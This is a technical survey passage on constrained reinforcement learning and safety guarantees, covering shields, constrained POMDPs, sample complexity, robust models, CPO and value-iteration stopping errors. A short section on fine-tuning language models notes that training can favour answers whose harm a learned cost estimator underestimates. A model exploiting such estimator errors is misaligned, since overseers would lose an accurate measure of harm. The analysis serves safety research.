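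This argument doesn't require a good policy. It holds even for an untrained agent choosing at random among the permitted options, so the agent is also safe during training. "Safe" here means that each episode has at most the permitted risk, so accidents can still add up over many episodes. In one of the experiments, α was 0.05 and training took 25,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, which makes at least 250 episodes. The guarantee allows an average of 12.5 accidents in the first 250.

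The guarantee on return is weaker. If β is exactly the lowest achievable risk, the best policy inside the shield is also the best policy that meets the limit. If β is slightly too high, the shield excludes some safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in return disappears as β approaches the exact value, provided the safest policy has a risk strictly below α. Without this slack, even a tiny overestimate can exclude every policy. They give no rate at which the loss shrinks, and the learning algorithm that searches inside the shield may not find the best policy there.

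The shield requires the exact transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, but no model of rewards or of parts of the world that don't affect safety. In the Pac-Man experiment, the shield tracked the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but not the coins, which still left more than 100,000 states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the shield, and compared it with two established methods for constrained learning, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk, which was between 0.001 and 0.05, throughout training in all the environments. In four mazes with bombs or lava, it also came close to the maximum return of 1. It learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO where the shortest path led through the lava. The two constrained methods appeared to learn the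 constraint but failed to earn a good return, perhaps partly because the limits were so low. At a permitted risk of 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in two environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent, while the Lagrangian method still failed.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted options, so a tree search could also plan inside a shield. A misleading sample would then reduce the return without raising the risk above α. A shield may have to list far fewer states than the search faces. Nearly all of the 10¹⁷ states in the large Avoid mazes come from recording which of the 50 pieces of gold the robot has collected. The robot's survival depends only on its position on a 25 × 25 grid, so a shield would need about 625 states. The states in Manhattan can't be reduced this way, because lateness depends on the traffic and on the jobs that the vehicle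 has accepted.

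## What can be guaranteed when the agent cannot see the full state?

Suppose the crash probability of 0.2 on the delivery robot's fast route is an average over two road conditions that the robot can't see. On half of all mornings the road is icy, and the fast route crashes with probability 0.4. On the other mornings the road is dry, and the fast route never crashes. A sensor reports "ice" or "dry" before each delivery and is right 80% of the time.

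This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability P(o | a, s′) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a), summed over s,

where P(o | b, a) makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in ice. A reading of "ice" raises this to 0.8 and a reading of "dry" lowers it to 0.2, so the fast route then leads to 0.32 or 0.08 expected crashes.

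The goal in a constrained POMDP is to maximize expected return while keeping expected cost within a limit, with both expectations also taken over the hidden states. With a limit of 0.1, the robot should always go fast when the sensor reads "dry", which uses 0.04 of the limit. The remaining 0.06 lets it go fast with probability 0.375 when the sensor reads "ice". Its expected return is then 8.125, compared with 7 without a sensor and 8.5 if it could see the road.

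### Limits on exact solution

The belief summarises everything in the history that matters for the future, so a constrained POMDP is a CMDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the linear program for CMDPs does not apply directly.

Over an infinite horizon without discounting, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. No algorithm can even approximate the best probability for every POMDP. If the cost is the probability of missing the goal, it is also undecidable whether any policy is feasible.

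Discounting makes approximation possible, although exact threshold questions remain undecidable. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, all costs after step 66 add less than 0.01 to the discounted total. A planner could stop at that step, treat every history as a state and solve the linear program. However, with two actions and two observations, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of that length.

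Finite-horizon problems are solvable in principle but hard. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) cites the classical result that solving POMDPs to optimality is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. But for any fixed horizon, a planner can find an approximately optimal and approximately feasible policy in time polynomial in the size of the model, according to a 2019 result cited in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026). The running time can still grow very quickly with the horizon.

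### Exact updates and sampled beliefs

A plan that specifies a first action and what to do after each observation has an expected return and an expected cost for each hidden state. Its return and cost at a belief are the averages of these values, weighted by the probability the belief gives each state. For example, the fast route has a return of 10 whether the road is icy or dry, and a cost of 0.4 if it is icy and 0 if it is dry.

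Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, store both lists for each plan and work backwards, combining plans for later steps into plans for earlier ones. At each belief they select the plan with the best return among those within the limit. An ordinary POMDP solver keeps the collection small by deleting any plan that is never the best, which takes one linear program per plan. With a limit, a plan with a lower return may be needed at beliefs where better plans exceed the limit. The test for deleting a plan therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for each competing plan, which makes it a mixed-integer program.

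The resulting policies are deterministic, so the robot would go fast only after "dry" and earn 7. The deletion test is also stricter than a limit on the whole run. The test would delete a route that crashed with probability 0.15 on any road, because its cost would exceed 0.1 at every belief. But a robot that took this route after only one of the two readings would have 0.075 expected crashes, which is within a whole-run limit of 0.1.

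Isom and colleagues illustrate the method on a monitoring problem, where an alarm should sound soon after a hidden change but may be false with probability at most 0.2. The policy they report after four updates sounds the alarm once the probability of a change exceeds 0.4. If that rule runs until an alarm sounds, it breaks the limit. With their observation probabilities, one observation can raise the probability of a change from just under 0.4 to at most 0.73, so at least a quarter of alarms would be false. Four updates cover only four steps, which may explain the discrepancy. Isom and colleagues consider the method suitable for problems of modest size.

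Kim, Lee and colleagues also point out in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that randomising can improve the return. Their exact method for randomised policies requires solving a minimax quadratically constrained program, so they offer an approximation, CPBVI, which updates plans only at a sample of beliefs. Each sampled belief comes with an admissible cost, the amount the agent may still incur from there.

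Walraven and Spaan say that CPBVI does not guarantee the limit, because costs computed at sampled beliefs are exact only if the sample includes every belief the agent can reach. Suppose the planner has sampled the robot's beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, but the sensor sometimes fails and leaves the belief at 0.5. If the robot goes fast on those mornings, it has 0.2 expected crashes that the plan didn't account for. Missing a belief is less serious for return, because an agent that picks the highest-valued stored plan at each new belief gets at least the return the planner calculated, whereas its cost can be higher than calculated.

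A third method, CALP, treats the sampled beliefs as the states of a CMDP and solves the usual linear program over occupancies. The agent's next belief is usually not in the sample, so the program is only approximate, but its value is an upper bound on the best return. The planner converts the solution into a finite-state controller, whose true cost it can calculate. A binary search produces the final controller, which Walraven and Spaan describe as respecting the limit.

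### Column generation with finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is a graph that replaces the belief at run time. Each node specifies an action, and each possible observation leads to another node. The agent only has to remember its current node.

The advantage for safety is that the controller's cost is easy to compute exactly. For a node q with action a, the expected remaining cost in state s is

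V(q, s) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) P(o | a, s′) V(qᵒ, s′), summed over s′ and o,

where qᵒ is the node that follows observation o. Averaging V at the starting node over the initial belief gives the controller's expected cost. Over 24 steps with five observations, a policy can encounter about 10¹⁶ beliefs in the last step alone. A controller with 100 nodes per step and five hidden states needs only 12,000 values.

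Walraven and Spaan use these controllers in CGCP, a version of column generation for finite horizons without discounting. As before, a master program mixes the listed policies and sets the multiplier λ. Each round then adds a policy as follows.

1. Run a point-based POMDP solver on the reward r − λc for a limited time. It returns a set of plans and an upper bound on the best priced return.
2. Turn the plans into a controller, with one node per plan. Each observation leads to the plan that is best at the updated belief.
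3. Compute the controller's exact return and cost, and add it to the list.
4. Add λ times the limit to the upper bound from step 1, which gives a dual bound. Stop if the mix is close enough to it. Otherwise solve the master program again and start another round, allowing the solver more time if the price has not changed.

For the robot on the icy road, the list of policies starts with always going the safe way. With a penalty of 0 per crash, the solver adds always going fast. An equal mix of the two has an expected return of 7, and the penalty becomes 30. At that penalty, the best policy goes fast only after "dry". Using this policy with probability 0.625 and always going fast otherwise gives an expected return of 8.125 and 0.1 expected crashes. The penalty is then 18.75, at which the dual bound is also 8.125, so this mix is optimal.

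The approximate solver may miss the best policy, but the mix of controllers stays feasible because each controller's cost is exact. The dual bound stays valid because it uses the solver's upper bound. Turning plans into a controller can change their return, because the agent may reach a node with a different belief from the one used to create it. In tests on six problems, the return changed by less than 1%.

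CGCP limits expected cost only from the start of the run, so it can break the recursive constraints of Ho and colleagues.

In the first experiments, a robot with an uncertain position had ten steps to reach a goal worth 1,000 and could make only a limited number of moves on average. The table shows the results for a limit of four moves. The gap is the difference between the return and the method's upper bound.

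| Problem | Hidden states | CGCP return (gap) | Time | CALP return (gap) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 11 | 950 (0) | 0.07 s | 950 (0) | 0.18 s |
| 4x3 | 11 | 815.6 (0.1) | 1 s | 811.2 (4.5) | 28 s |
| Maze20 | 20 | 182.5 (14.5) | 1,107 s | 62.0 (199.3) | 2,306 s |
| Hallway | 60 | 240.2 (102.3) | 1,025 s | 88.7 (313.8) | 2,097 s |

CGCP is clearly better on the larger problems, but these have only 60 states. A fully observed problem of that size would be trivial to solve with a linear program. Even after 17 minutes on Hallway, CGCP's bound does not rule out a policy with a 43% higher return.

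Several small problems that share a budget suit the method better. Walraven and Spaan planned the maintenance of two to six bridges over 24 steps, with five hidden states per bridge. The budgets ranged from 20% to 80% of what an unconstrained policy would spend. The gap was never more than 0.6% of the return, and planning took between 6 and 25 minutes. In two of the 20 cases, the reported expected cost was about 0.01% above the limit, which exact evaluation should have ruled out. With two bridges and a budget of 667, the standard deviation of spending across individual runs was 119, so many runs must have gone over budget.

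### Limiting the probability of a failure

Santana and colleagues published RAO* in 2016 for chance constraints in POMDPs. It searches forward from the initial belief for the best deterministic policy whose probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most α. The risk at a belief b follows the recursion

risk(b) = u(b) + (1 − u(b)) × the average risk at the next belief,

where u(b) is the probability that the state is unsafe now. The next belief assumes that no failure has occurred so far, because a run can only fail for the first time once.

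Suppose the robot has no sensor and makes two fast trips on the same morning. The first crashes with probability 0.2. If it doesn't crash, the road is more likely to be dry, so the belief in ice falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The second trip then crashes with probability 0.15, so the probability of at least one crash is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32. The expected number of crashes is higher, at 0.4, because it counts mornings with two crashes twice.

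RAO* uses a lower bound on the risk of beliefs it has not explored and discards a branch only if this bound is too high, so it never discards a branch because it overestimated the risk. But the bound can be below the true risk, so the risk estimate is a guarantee only once the search has explored every belief that the chosen policy can reach. Chatterjee and colleagues' example of a badly underestimated risk comes from stopping the search early. RAO* also assumes a finite horizon and exact probabilities. Since its policies are deterministic, the robot with a sensor would earn 7 instead of 8.125.

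### Planning with safe building blocks

Search becomes easier if the agent chooses among ready-made controllers, called options, instead of single actions. An option such as "find out where you are, then stop" can run for many steps, so the search tree needs fewer levels. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) combines options with a tree search guided by a weight on cost, much like CC-POMCP. Its algorithm, COBeTS, gives each option the remaining cost budget, which is the original limit minus the expected cost of each action so far, adjusted for discounting.

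COBeTS provably keeps the cost limit, however short the search, if every option is feasible for the budget it receives. This is a strong assumption because the formal definition of an option's cost includes all costs incurred afterwards, even under later options. The first option is therefore feasible only if the whole run meets the limit, which someone designing a single option can't check.

With COBeTS, the total can exceed the limit even if each option keeps its own expected cost within budget, because COBeTS deducts only the expected cost of the actions taken. The same problem arose with the robot that tossed a coin for its first delivery, took the safe route and then used the full limit on the second. The total stays within the limit if each option keeps its accumulated cost within budget after every possible sequence of observations, but this requirement excludes many useful options.

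Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS on a robot that doesn't know its position and has to stop near 0. Its sensor works best at position 10, but each step above position 12 incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.1. The robot starts near 2, so moving 10 steps at once would be too risky. Over 100 runs, COBeTS averaged a return of 68.6 and a cost of 0.027, while the better of two searches without options averaged a return of 5.9. When given only options that were feasible from the initial belief, COBeTS stayed within the cost limit even with very few simulations.

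They also planned underground carbon dioxide storage, with a limit of one in a million on expected leakage cost. COBeTS had no leaks in ten runs, but this is consistent with a leak probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten runs are too few to verify such a small limit, so any assurance that it is met would have to come from the options.

### Learning with a short memory

All these methods plan with a known model. Zaccaria and colleagues study an agent that must learn by acting, and say theirs is the first result of this kind to bound both return and violation after a finite number of iterations.

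The agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations, and each such window becomes a state of an ordinary CMDP. This works only if older information stops mattering, a condition called filter stability. It requires that, after the same action and observation, the distance between any two beliefs about the current state shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and 1.

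The assumption would fail if the road stayed icy or dry all year. Another reading of "ice" would then move beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.8, which are just as far apart, and an old reading would be as informative as a new one. The assumption becomes plausible if the road changes often enough and each reading reveals little.

When rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the window changes the return and cost of any policy that uses it by at most

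w = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

The planner can lower the cost limit by w, and every policy that is feasible in the window model is then feasible in the real problem. This requires slack of more than 2w, meaning that some policy stays that far below the original limit. Combining the paper's bounds, the best policy in the window model loses at most

2w + 2w / ((1 − γ)(slack − 2w))

of return. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and l = 11, w is about 0.1. If the slack is 1, the loss could be as high as 2.6, when no policy can earn more than 10. With five observations and four actions, there are already about 10¹⁵ windows of full length. Longer windows reduce the error geometrically but increase the number of states exponentially.

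In each iteration, the learning algorithm estimates the current policy's values from experience, shifts probability towards actions with a higher return minus weighted cost, and raises the weight if the estimated cost is above the limit or lowers it otherwise. After K iterations, the bounds on the average loss of return and the average constraint violation each consist of the window error, the error of the value estimates, and a term that shrinks as 1/√K. The theorem assumes a method for estimating values with a known expected error, and the paper names two existing methods that could be used.

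Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent receives one of five observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. As the number of iterations grew, the average loss and violation settled near zero, and they were closer to zero with longer windows. The main experiment used exact policy values, so it tested the effect of the window but not the effect of learning from samples.

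The bounds apply to the average over all K policies, and the paper states that they guarantee neither safety in each iteration nor the quality of the final policy. Costs above and below the limit cancel before the violation is measured, so the last policy may break the limit even if the measured violation is zero. As with other mixture policies, the bound holds in deployment only on average, for a policy drawn at random from all K. The agent also uses these policies while it learns, and the theorem allows some of them to far exceed the limit.

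## What is left of the guarantee when the model is estimated from data?

A policy that uses its whole cost limit leaves no room for error in the transition probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's fast route actually crashes with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss then leads to 0.125 expected crashes, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. If the owner knows only that the probability is at most 0.25 and plans for that value, the robot may take the fast route 40% of the time and earns 6.4 instead of 7.

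The owner could get the figure of 0.25 from data. If the owner observes 600 trips on the fast route, then by Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the true crash rate exceeds the observed rate by more than 0.05. If 120 of those trips end in a crash, the observed rate is 0.2 and the owner can plan for 0.25. Shrinking the margin to 0.005 takes 60,000 trips and about 12,000 crashes, and raises the return to 6.93. Needing that many trips and crashes is a good reason to collect the data in a simulator.

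### How a small error grows over a long run

In a single delivery, an error of 0.05 in the crash probability changes the expected number of crashes by at most 0.05. In a longer run, a wrong probability also leads to wrong predictions about which states the agent will reach, and the costs in those states add up.

Let costs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated probabilities P̂ differ from the true probabilities P by at most e, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Take any stationary policy, and let V(s) and V̂(s) be its expected discounted cost from state s in the true and the estimated model. The immediate costs cancel, so V̂(s) − V(s) is the average, over the policy's actions, of

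γ Σ (P̂ − P) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V̂(s′) − V(s′)), summed over s′.

In the first term, the differences P̂ − P sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting the midpoint leaves values of at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size. The first term is therefore at most γe/(2(1 − γ)). The second is at most γD, where D is the largest difference between V̂ and V in any state. Together,

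D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrongly predicted transition can change the total cost, and the other reflects the number of steps at which such an error can occur. The same bound holds for the return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, about half the maximum possible cost of 100. Errors of that order can occur. Suppose a machine runs forever without cost in the model, but in reality fails with probability 0.005 per step and then costs 1 on every later step. Here e is 0.01, the model predicts a cost of 0, and the true expected cost is about 33. To guarantee an error of at most 1, e can be at most about 0.0002.

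A planner can make a policy safe by lowering the cost limit by D before solving the estimated CMDP. But if the limit is 10 and D is 49.5, the lowered limit is −39.5, which no policy can meet.

### How many samples are enough

Vaswani and colleagues work out how much data a planner needs if it can draw random next states from a simulator. For relaxed feasibility, where both the loss of return and the excess cost may be up to ε, their algorithm needs about

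SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, leaving out constants and logarithms, for S states and A actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is a million samples for each state and action. An ordinary MDP needs the same number, so a constraint that tolerates small violations makes learning essentially no harder. The best earlier method of this type needed S times as many.

The bound on e would give a worse result, because it allows for the errors in every state shifting the cost in the same direction. Even for actions with only two possible outcomes, it would multiply the number of samples needed by another 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

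The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw the same number of next states for every state and action, and use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities.
2. Shift the cost limit. For relaxed feasibility, raise it by 3ε/8, so that estimation error doesn't exclude the truly optimal policy. For strict feasibility, lower it, so that the result meets the real limit despite the error.
3. Solve the estimated MDP at the current price per unit of cost, after adding a tiny random amount to each reward. Then raise the price if the policy exceeds the shifted limit and lower it otherwise, rounding it to a grid.
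4. Repeat step 3 many times and return a mixture of all the policies.

The policies depend on the same samples as the estimates used to evaluate them, so the usual inequalities for a policy fixed in advance don't apply. Restricting the Lagrange multipliers to a finite grid lets the proof cover all their possible values at once.

For strict feasibility, the number of samples also depends on the slack ζ, the cost limit minus the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. To see why, suppose the planner lowers the limit by Δ. Mixing the optimal policy with the safest one, and giving the safest a weight of Δ/ζ, lowers the cost by Δ. This loses at most Δ/ζ of the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ). The loss stays within ε if Δ is at most ε(1 − γ)ζ, and Vaswani and colleagues use a twentieth of that. The planner then has to know costs to within about Δ. Putting ε(1 − γ)ζ in place of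 ε in the relaxed formula gives

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The ratio of the two formulas is (largest possible total cost / slack)². If the largest possible total cost is 100, zero violation takes 100 times as many samples when the slack is 10, and 10,000 times as many when the slack is 1.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that every algorithm needs about this many samples on some problems. The extra samples required for strict feasibility are therefore not due to a weakness in their method. With no slack, no amount of data is enough. If the robot's safest route crashed with probability exactly 0.1, no finite number of trips could rule out a probability of 0.1001, at which no policy would be feasible.

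"Strict" still means that the mixture's expected cost is within the limit with high probability over the samples. The algorithm is also much less efficient in computation than in data. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the theorem uses on the order of 100 million rounds, and each round requires solving a full MDP. A single linear program would solve the estimated CMDP, but the proof relies on this particular sequence of MDPs with cost penalties in their rewards.

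For several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines slack as the margin that one policy can keep on all of them at once. This can be much smaller than the margins possible on each limit alone. The traveller who may use 5 units each of fuel and time can keep a margin of 4 on fuel by always going slowly, or 3 on time by always going fast. The best margin on both at once is 0.57, from going slowly one time in seven and taking the medium option otherwise.

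For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the limit, and its sample bound again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies relaxed and strict feasibility in linear CMDPs, where known features describe the transitions.

### Planning against every plausible model

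If no more data is available, the planner can use a set of models instead of a single estimate. In a robust CMDP, a policy is feasible if it meets the limit under every model in the set, and the planner maximises the policy's lowest return across the set. If the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, any feasible policy also meets the limit under the true model with at least that probability.

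Suppose the owner doesn't know how busy the fast route is. If it is quiet, the robot earns 10 and crashes with probability 0.25. If it is busy, the robot earns 8 and crashes with probability 0.15. The crash limit has to hold even if the route is quiet, so the robot may go fast at most 40% of the time. It can then count on a return of 5.6, which is what it earns if the route is busy. The 40% therefore comes from the quiet-route model and the 5.6 from the busy-route model.

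This is why the usual methods for CMDPs don't apply directly. A linear program uses one table of occupancies, but a policy has different occupancies under each model. Adding a penalty for cost fails for a similar reason. With a penalty of 20 per crash, the fast route's return minus its expected penalty is 10 − 5 = 5 on a quiet road and 8 − 3 = 5 on a busy one. A standard robust MDP solver would always choose the fast route, because the safe route scores only 4. But combining the fast route's lowest return with its highest penalty gives 8 − 5 = 3, which is worse than the safe route.

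Some parts of the problem remain easy if the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Dynamic programming can then compute the worst-case cost of a given policy by solving an MDP in which an opponent picks the probabilities. It can also find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which shows whether a single cost limit can be met in the worst case.

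Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. For example, the same weather may affect every street, so the crash probabilities rise and fall together. For general non-rectangular sets, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard. The planner can enlarge the set until it is rectangular, which is safe but pessimistic, because the larger set allows each street to have its own worst weather. A rectangular set is also pessimistic when a hundred streets are estimated separately, because it allows all hundred estimates to be wrong in the same direction, although their errors would mostly cancel.

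### Learning by acting

Without a simulator, an agent has to visit a state to learn about it. Liu and colleagues show that this need not take more data than learning with a simulator. For episodes of H steps, their bounds are SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, leaving out constants and logarithms. These match the simulator results with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). The final guarantee is again for a mixture.

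Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, use optimism to guide exploration. The agent puts a confidence interval around each estimated transition probability, then chooses the combination of policy and model with the best objective among those that appear to meet the limits. A linear program can do this if it has a variable for every step, state, action and next state, because the confidence intervals then become linear inequalities. The agent follows the policy until it has visited some state-action pair often enough, then plans again.

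Optimism about costs makes the agent take too much risk at first. If the plausible crash probabilities run from 0.15 to 0.25, the robot plans for 0.15 and goes fast two times out of three. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected number of crashes is 0.133. But the frequent fast trips narrow the interval more quickly than if the robot had planned for 0.25.

Kalagarla and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a policy more than ε from optimal or more than ε over a limit is at most about

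(SAC²H²/ε²) log(1/δ),

where C is the largest number of possible next states for any action. The bad episodes can come at any time. The constants are also enormous. With 100 states, 4 actions, 3 possible next states, 20 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published settings make the agent wait for about 13 million visits to some state and action before it plans for a second time. That takes more than 600,000 episodes, in which the agent follows a policy based on no data at all.

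### Staying within the limit while learning

The E4 algorithm ("Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape") is designed to meet the limit during learning too. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to have accurate estimates.

- In known states, the agent plans with its estimated model and a reduced limit. It either follows a nearly optimal policy or, if it can't find one yet, heads for an unknown state.
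- In unknown states, it assumes the highest possible cost at every step and the worst transition probabilities in a confidence set. It tries the actions it has taken least often, and leaves for the known states while it can still afford the trip.
- Back in known states, it follows a low-cost policy for a while before exploring again.

In a worked example with γ = 0.98, the limit is 25 out of a possible 50, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most 3 steps on average. One visit to the unknown states may last 21 steps, 18 for trying actions and 3 for escaping. The agent then follows the low-cost policy for 196 steps.

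The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost from every state the agent reaches stays within the limit, and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. But the number of visits needed before a state counts as known grows as (STG/ε)⁴, where T is the number of steps that matter after discounting and G is the largest possible total. With the example's figures and only ten states, that is about 10²⁰ visits per state, ignoring constants.

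The assumptions are also demanding. The agent must have a low-cost policy from every known state and a way back to known states from every unknown one. A wrecked robot has no way back, so the theorem does not cover this kind of accident, which many safety limits exist to prevent. The agent must also start with some known states so that it has somewhere to return to.

### Guarantees for the last policy

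To damp the oscillations of Lagrangian methods, Tran and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero, both with weight τ. The policy and the multiplier then have a single fixed point, and each exact update brings them closer to it.

Setting the derivative with respect to the Lagrange multiplier to zero shows that the policy at that resting point exceeds the limit by τ times the multiplier. For the robot, whose multiplier is about 30, τ = 0.001 gives an excess of 0.03, so it would go fast 65% of the time. Reducing τ to 0.0001 cuts the excess to 0.003, but the weaker damping slows convergence. This trade-off helps explain why guarantees for the last policy need so many episodes.

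For problems with a modest number of states, Tran and colleagues reduce the growth in the number of episodes from 1/ε¹⁴, in a 2024 analysis, to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the number by 64 instead of 16,384. For linear CMDPs, the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The guarantee assumes some slack and a policy class that can closely approximate each update. Policies from early in training may still break the limit. In a test on an artificial linear CMDP, the damped method oscillated less than the undamped one and was stable at the end.

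### When the proof covers a different update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy safe during training, even when the policies are neural networks that control simulated robots. CPO has to predict a new policy's cost from runs of the old one. It takes the old policy's cost and adds the expected change from the new policy's actions, averaged over the states the old policy visits.

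This estimate does not account for the new policy visiting different states. Changing the policy alters the probabilities of moving between states, much as an error in the model does, and the error bound again contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

Achiam and colleagues first describe an ideal update, which adds the worst-case prediction error to the estimated cost and requires the total to stay within the limit. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the return never falls. But when γ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the policy can hardly change.

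CPO therefore drops the error term and limits how far the policy may move at each update. If k is the permitted distance, measured as an average KL divergence, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2k) γM/(1 − γ)²,

where M is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's next action. With γ = 0.99, k = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. Costs between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 100, so the bound is useless at these settings. Bringing the excess down to 1 would require a k of about 0.0000005.

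The implementation departs further from the theory. It replaces the return and cost with linear approximations, estimates them from samples and checks the proposed step against those samples. If no permitted step appears feasible, it takes one meant only to reduce cost. It can also add a safety margin to the cost, in the form of a learned prediction of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

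In the experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit for three simulated bodies, including a humanoid with a 102-dimensional state. A method that adjusted the penalty on cost during training often exceeded the limit or was too cautious. When the penalty was fixed, the results were very sensitive to its size. For a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to huge costs, while a penalty of 5 produced a policy with no return. These results are a good reason to use CPO, but they come from only a few tasks, and the proof of feasibility applies to a different update from the one the program performs.

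### Which assumptions hold for language models

A developer can also describe fine-tuning a language model as a CMDP. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm. Two of the usual assumptions then look reasonable. The transitions are known exactly as long as the model only writes text, because each chosen token is added to the end of the text. Slack is also likely, since a model that refuses every request should cause little harm, provided the cost doesn't count refusals.

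Bounds that grow with the number of states are no use here, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens.

The main source of error is now the cost itself, which a second model may have to estimate from human judgements. If each answer gets one cost estimate and every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the error in the expected cost per answer is also at most 0.01, however long the text is. But the estimates have to be accurate for the trained model's answers. Accuracy on a random sample of earlier answers isn't enough, because training favours answers with a low estimated cost, including those whose harm the estimator underestimates.

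The transition probabilities are unknown for a language model that browses websites or runs programs. Much of the state is hidden from it, and other people and systems respond to what it does. A developer can train such an agent in a sandbox, which serves as the simulator, but the theorems guarantee its expected cost only in the sandbox. If the sandbox's transition probabilities differ from the real ones by 0.01 in total for some actions, the cost of a long task could again be off by tens of units on a scale of 100.

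## How can a policy's return and cost be checked independently of the planner?

Even with an exact model, a planner can report the wrong return or cost for its own policy. Programs have bugs, computers round numbers, and some widely used algorithms stop long before their answer is close to the correct value.

### A risk of 0.5 that looks like 0.0002

Suppose that at each step a robot crashes with probability 0.0001, reaches its goal with probability 0.0001, and otherwise repeats the step. The two endings are equally likely, so the risk of a crash is 0.5. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for such probabilities, starts from x = 0 and repeats the update

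new x = 0.0001 + 0.9998 × old x.

After n updates, x is the probability of a crash within n steps. A common rule is to stop updating once x changes by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x goes from 0 to 0.0001 and then to 0.00019998. The second change is just below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops and returns a risk of about 0.0002. A planner with a risk limit of 0.1 would accept this policy, although its true risk is 0.5.

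A tolerance of 0.000001 gives a much better answer, 0.495, but any fixed tolerance fails on a loop with small enough probabilities. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result can be arbitrarily wrong whatever the threshold. CARL's stopping rule has the same weakness.

Discounting avoids the problem because each update then multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The true value therefore differs from the current estimate by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. For γ = 0.99 that is 99 times the last change, and the planner can set its tolerance accordingly. The probability of ever crashing is undiscounted, so this bound does not apply to it.

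### Three ways to stop safely

Interval iteration runs the same update twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true risk always lies between the two sequences, so the gap between them bounds the error. For the robot, the gap after n updates is 0.9998ⁿ. It falls to 0.01 after 23,024 updates, when the bounds are 0.495 and 0.505.

The upper bound can stay too high if the agent can remain somewhere forever. Suppose a robot can either wait at its depot or take the fast route once, with a crash probability of 0.2. The highest crash risk under any policy is 0.2, but the update is x = max(x, 0.2), which leaves an upper bound of 1 unchanged. Interval iteration therefore begins by finding all end components, which are sets of states where the agent can circulate forever. To compute the highest risk, it merges each end component into a single state and removes the internal loops. To compute the lowest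 risk, it can treat an end component without a crash as safe, because the agent can stay there.

Kohlen and colleagues prove that the gap then shrinks to zero. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every run has some chance of ending, whatever the agent does. After i × I updates, the gap is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁱ. For the looping robot, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 46,050 updates, twice as many as the algorithm needs. With η = 0.1 and I = 10, the same guarantee requires about 460 billion updates, although the algorithm usually converges much faster.

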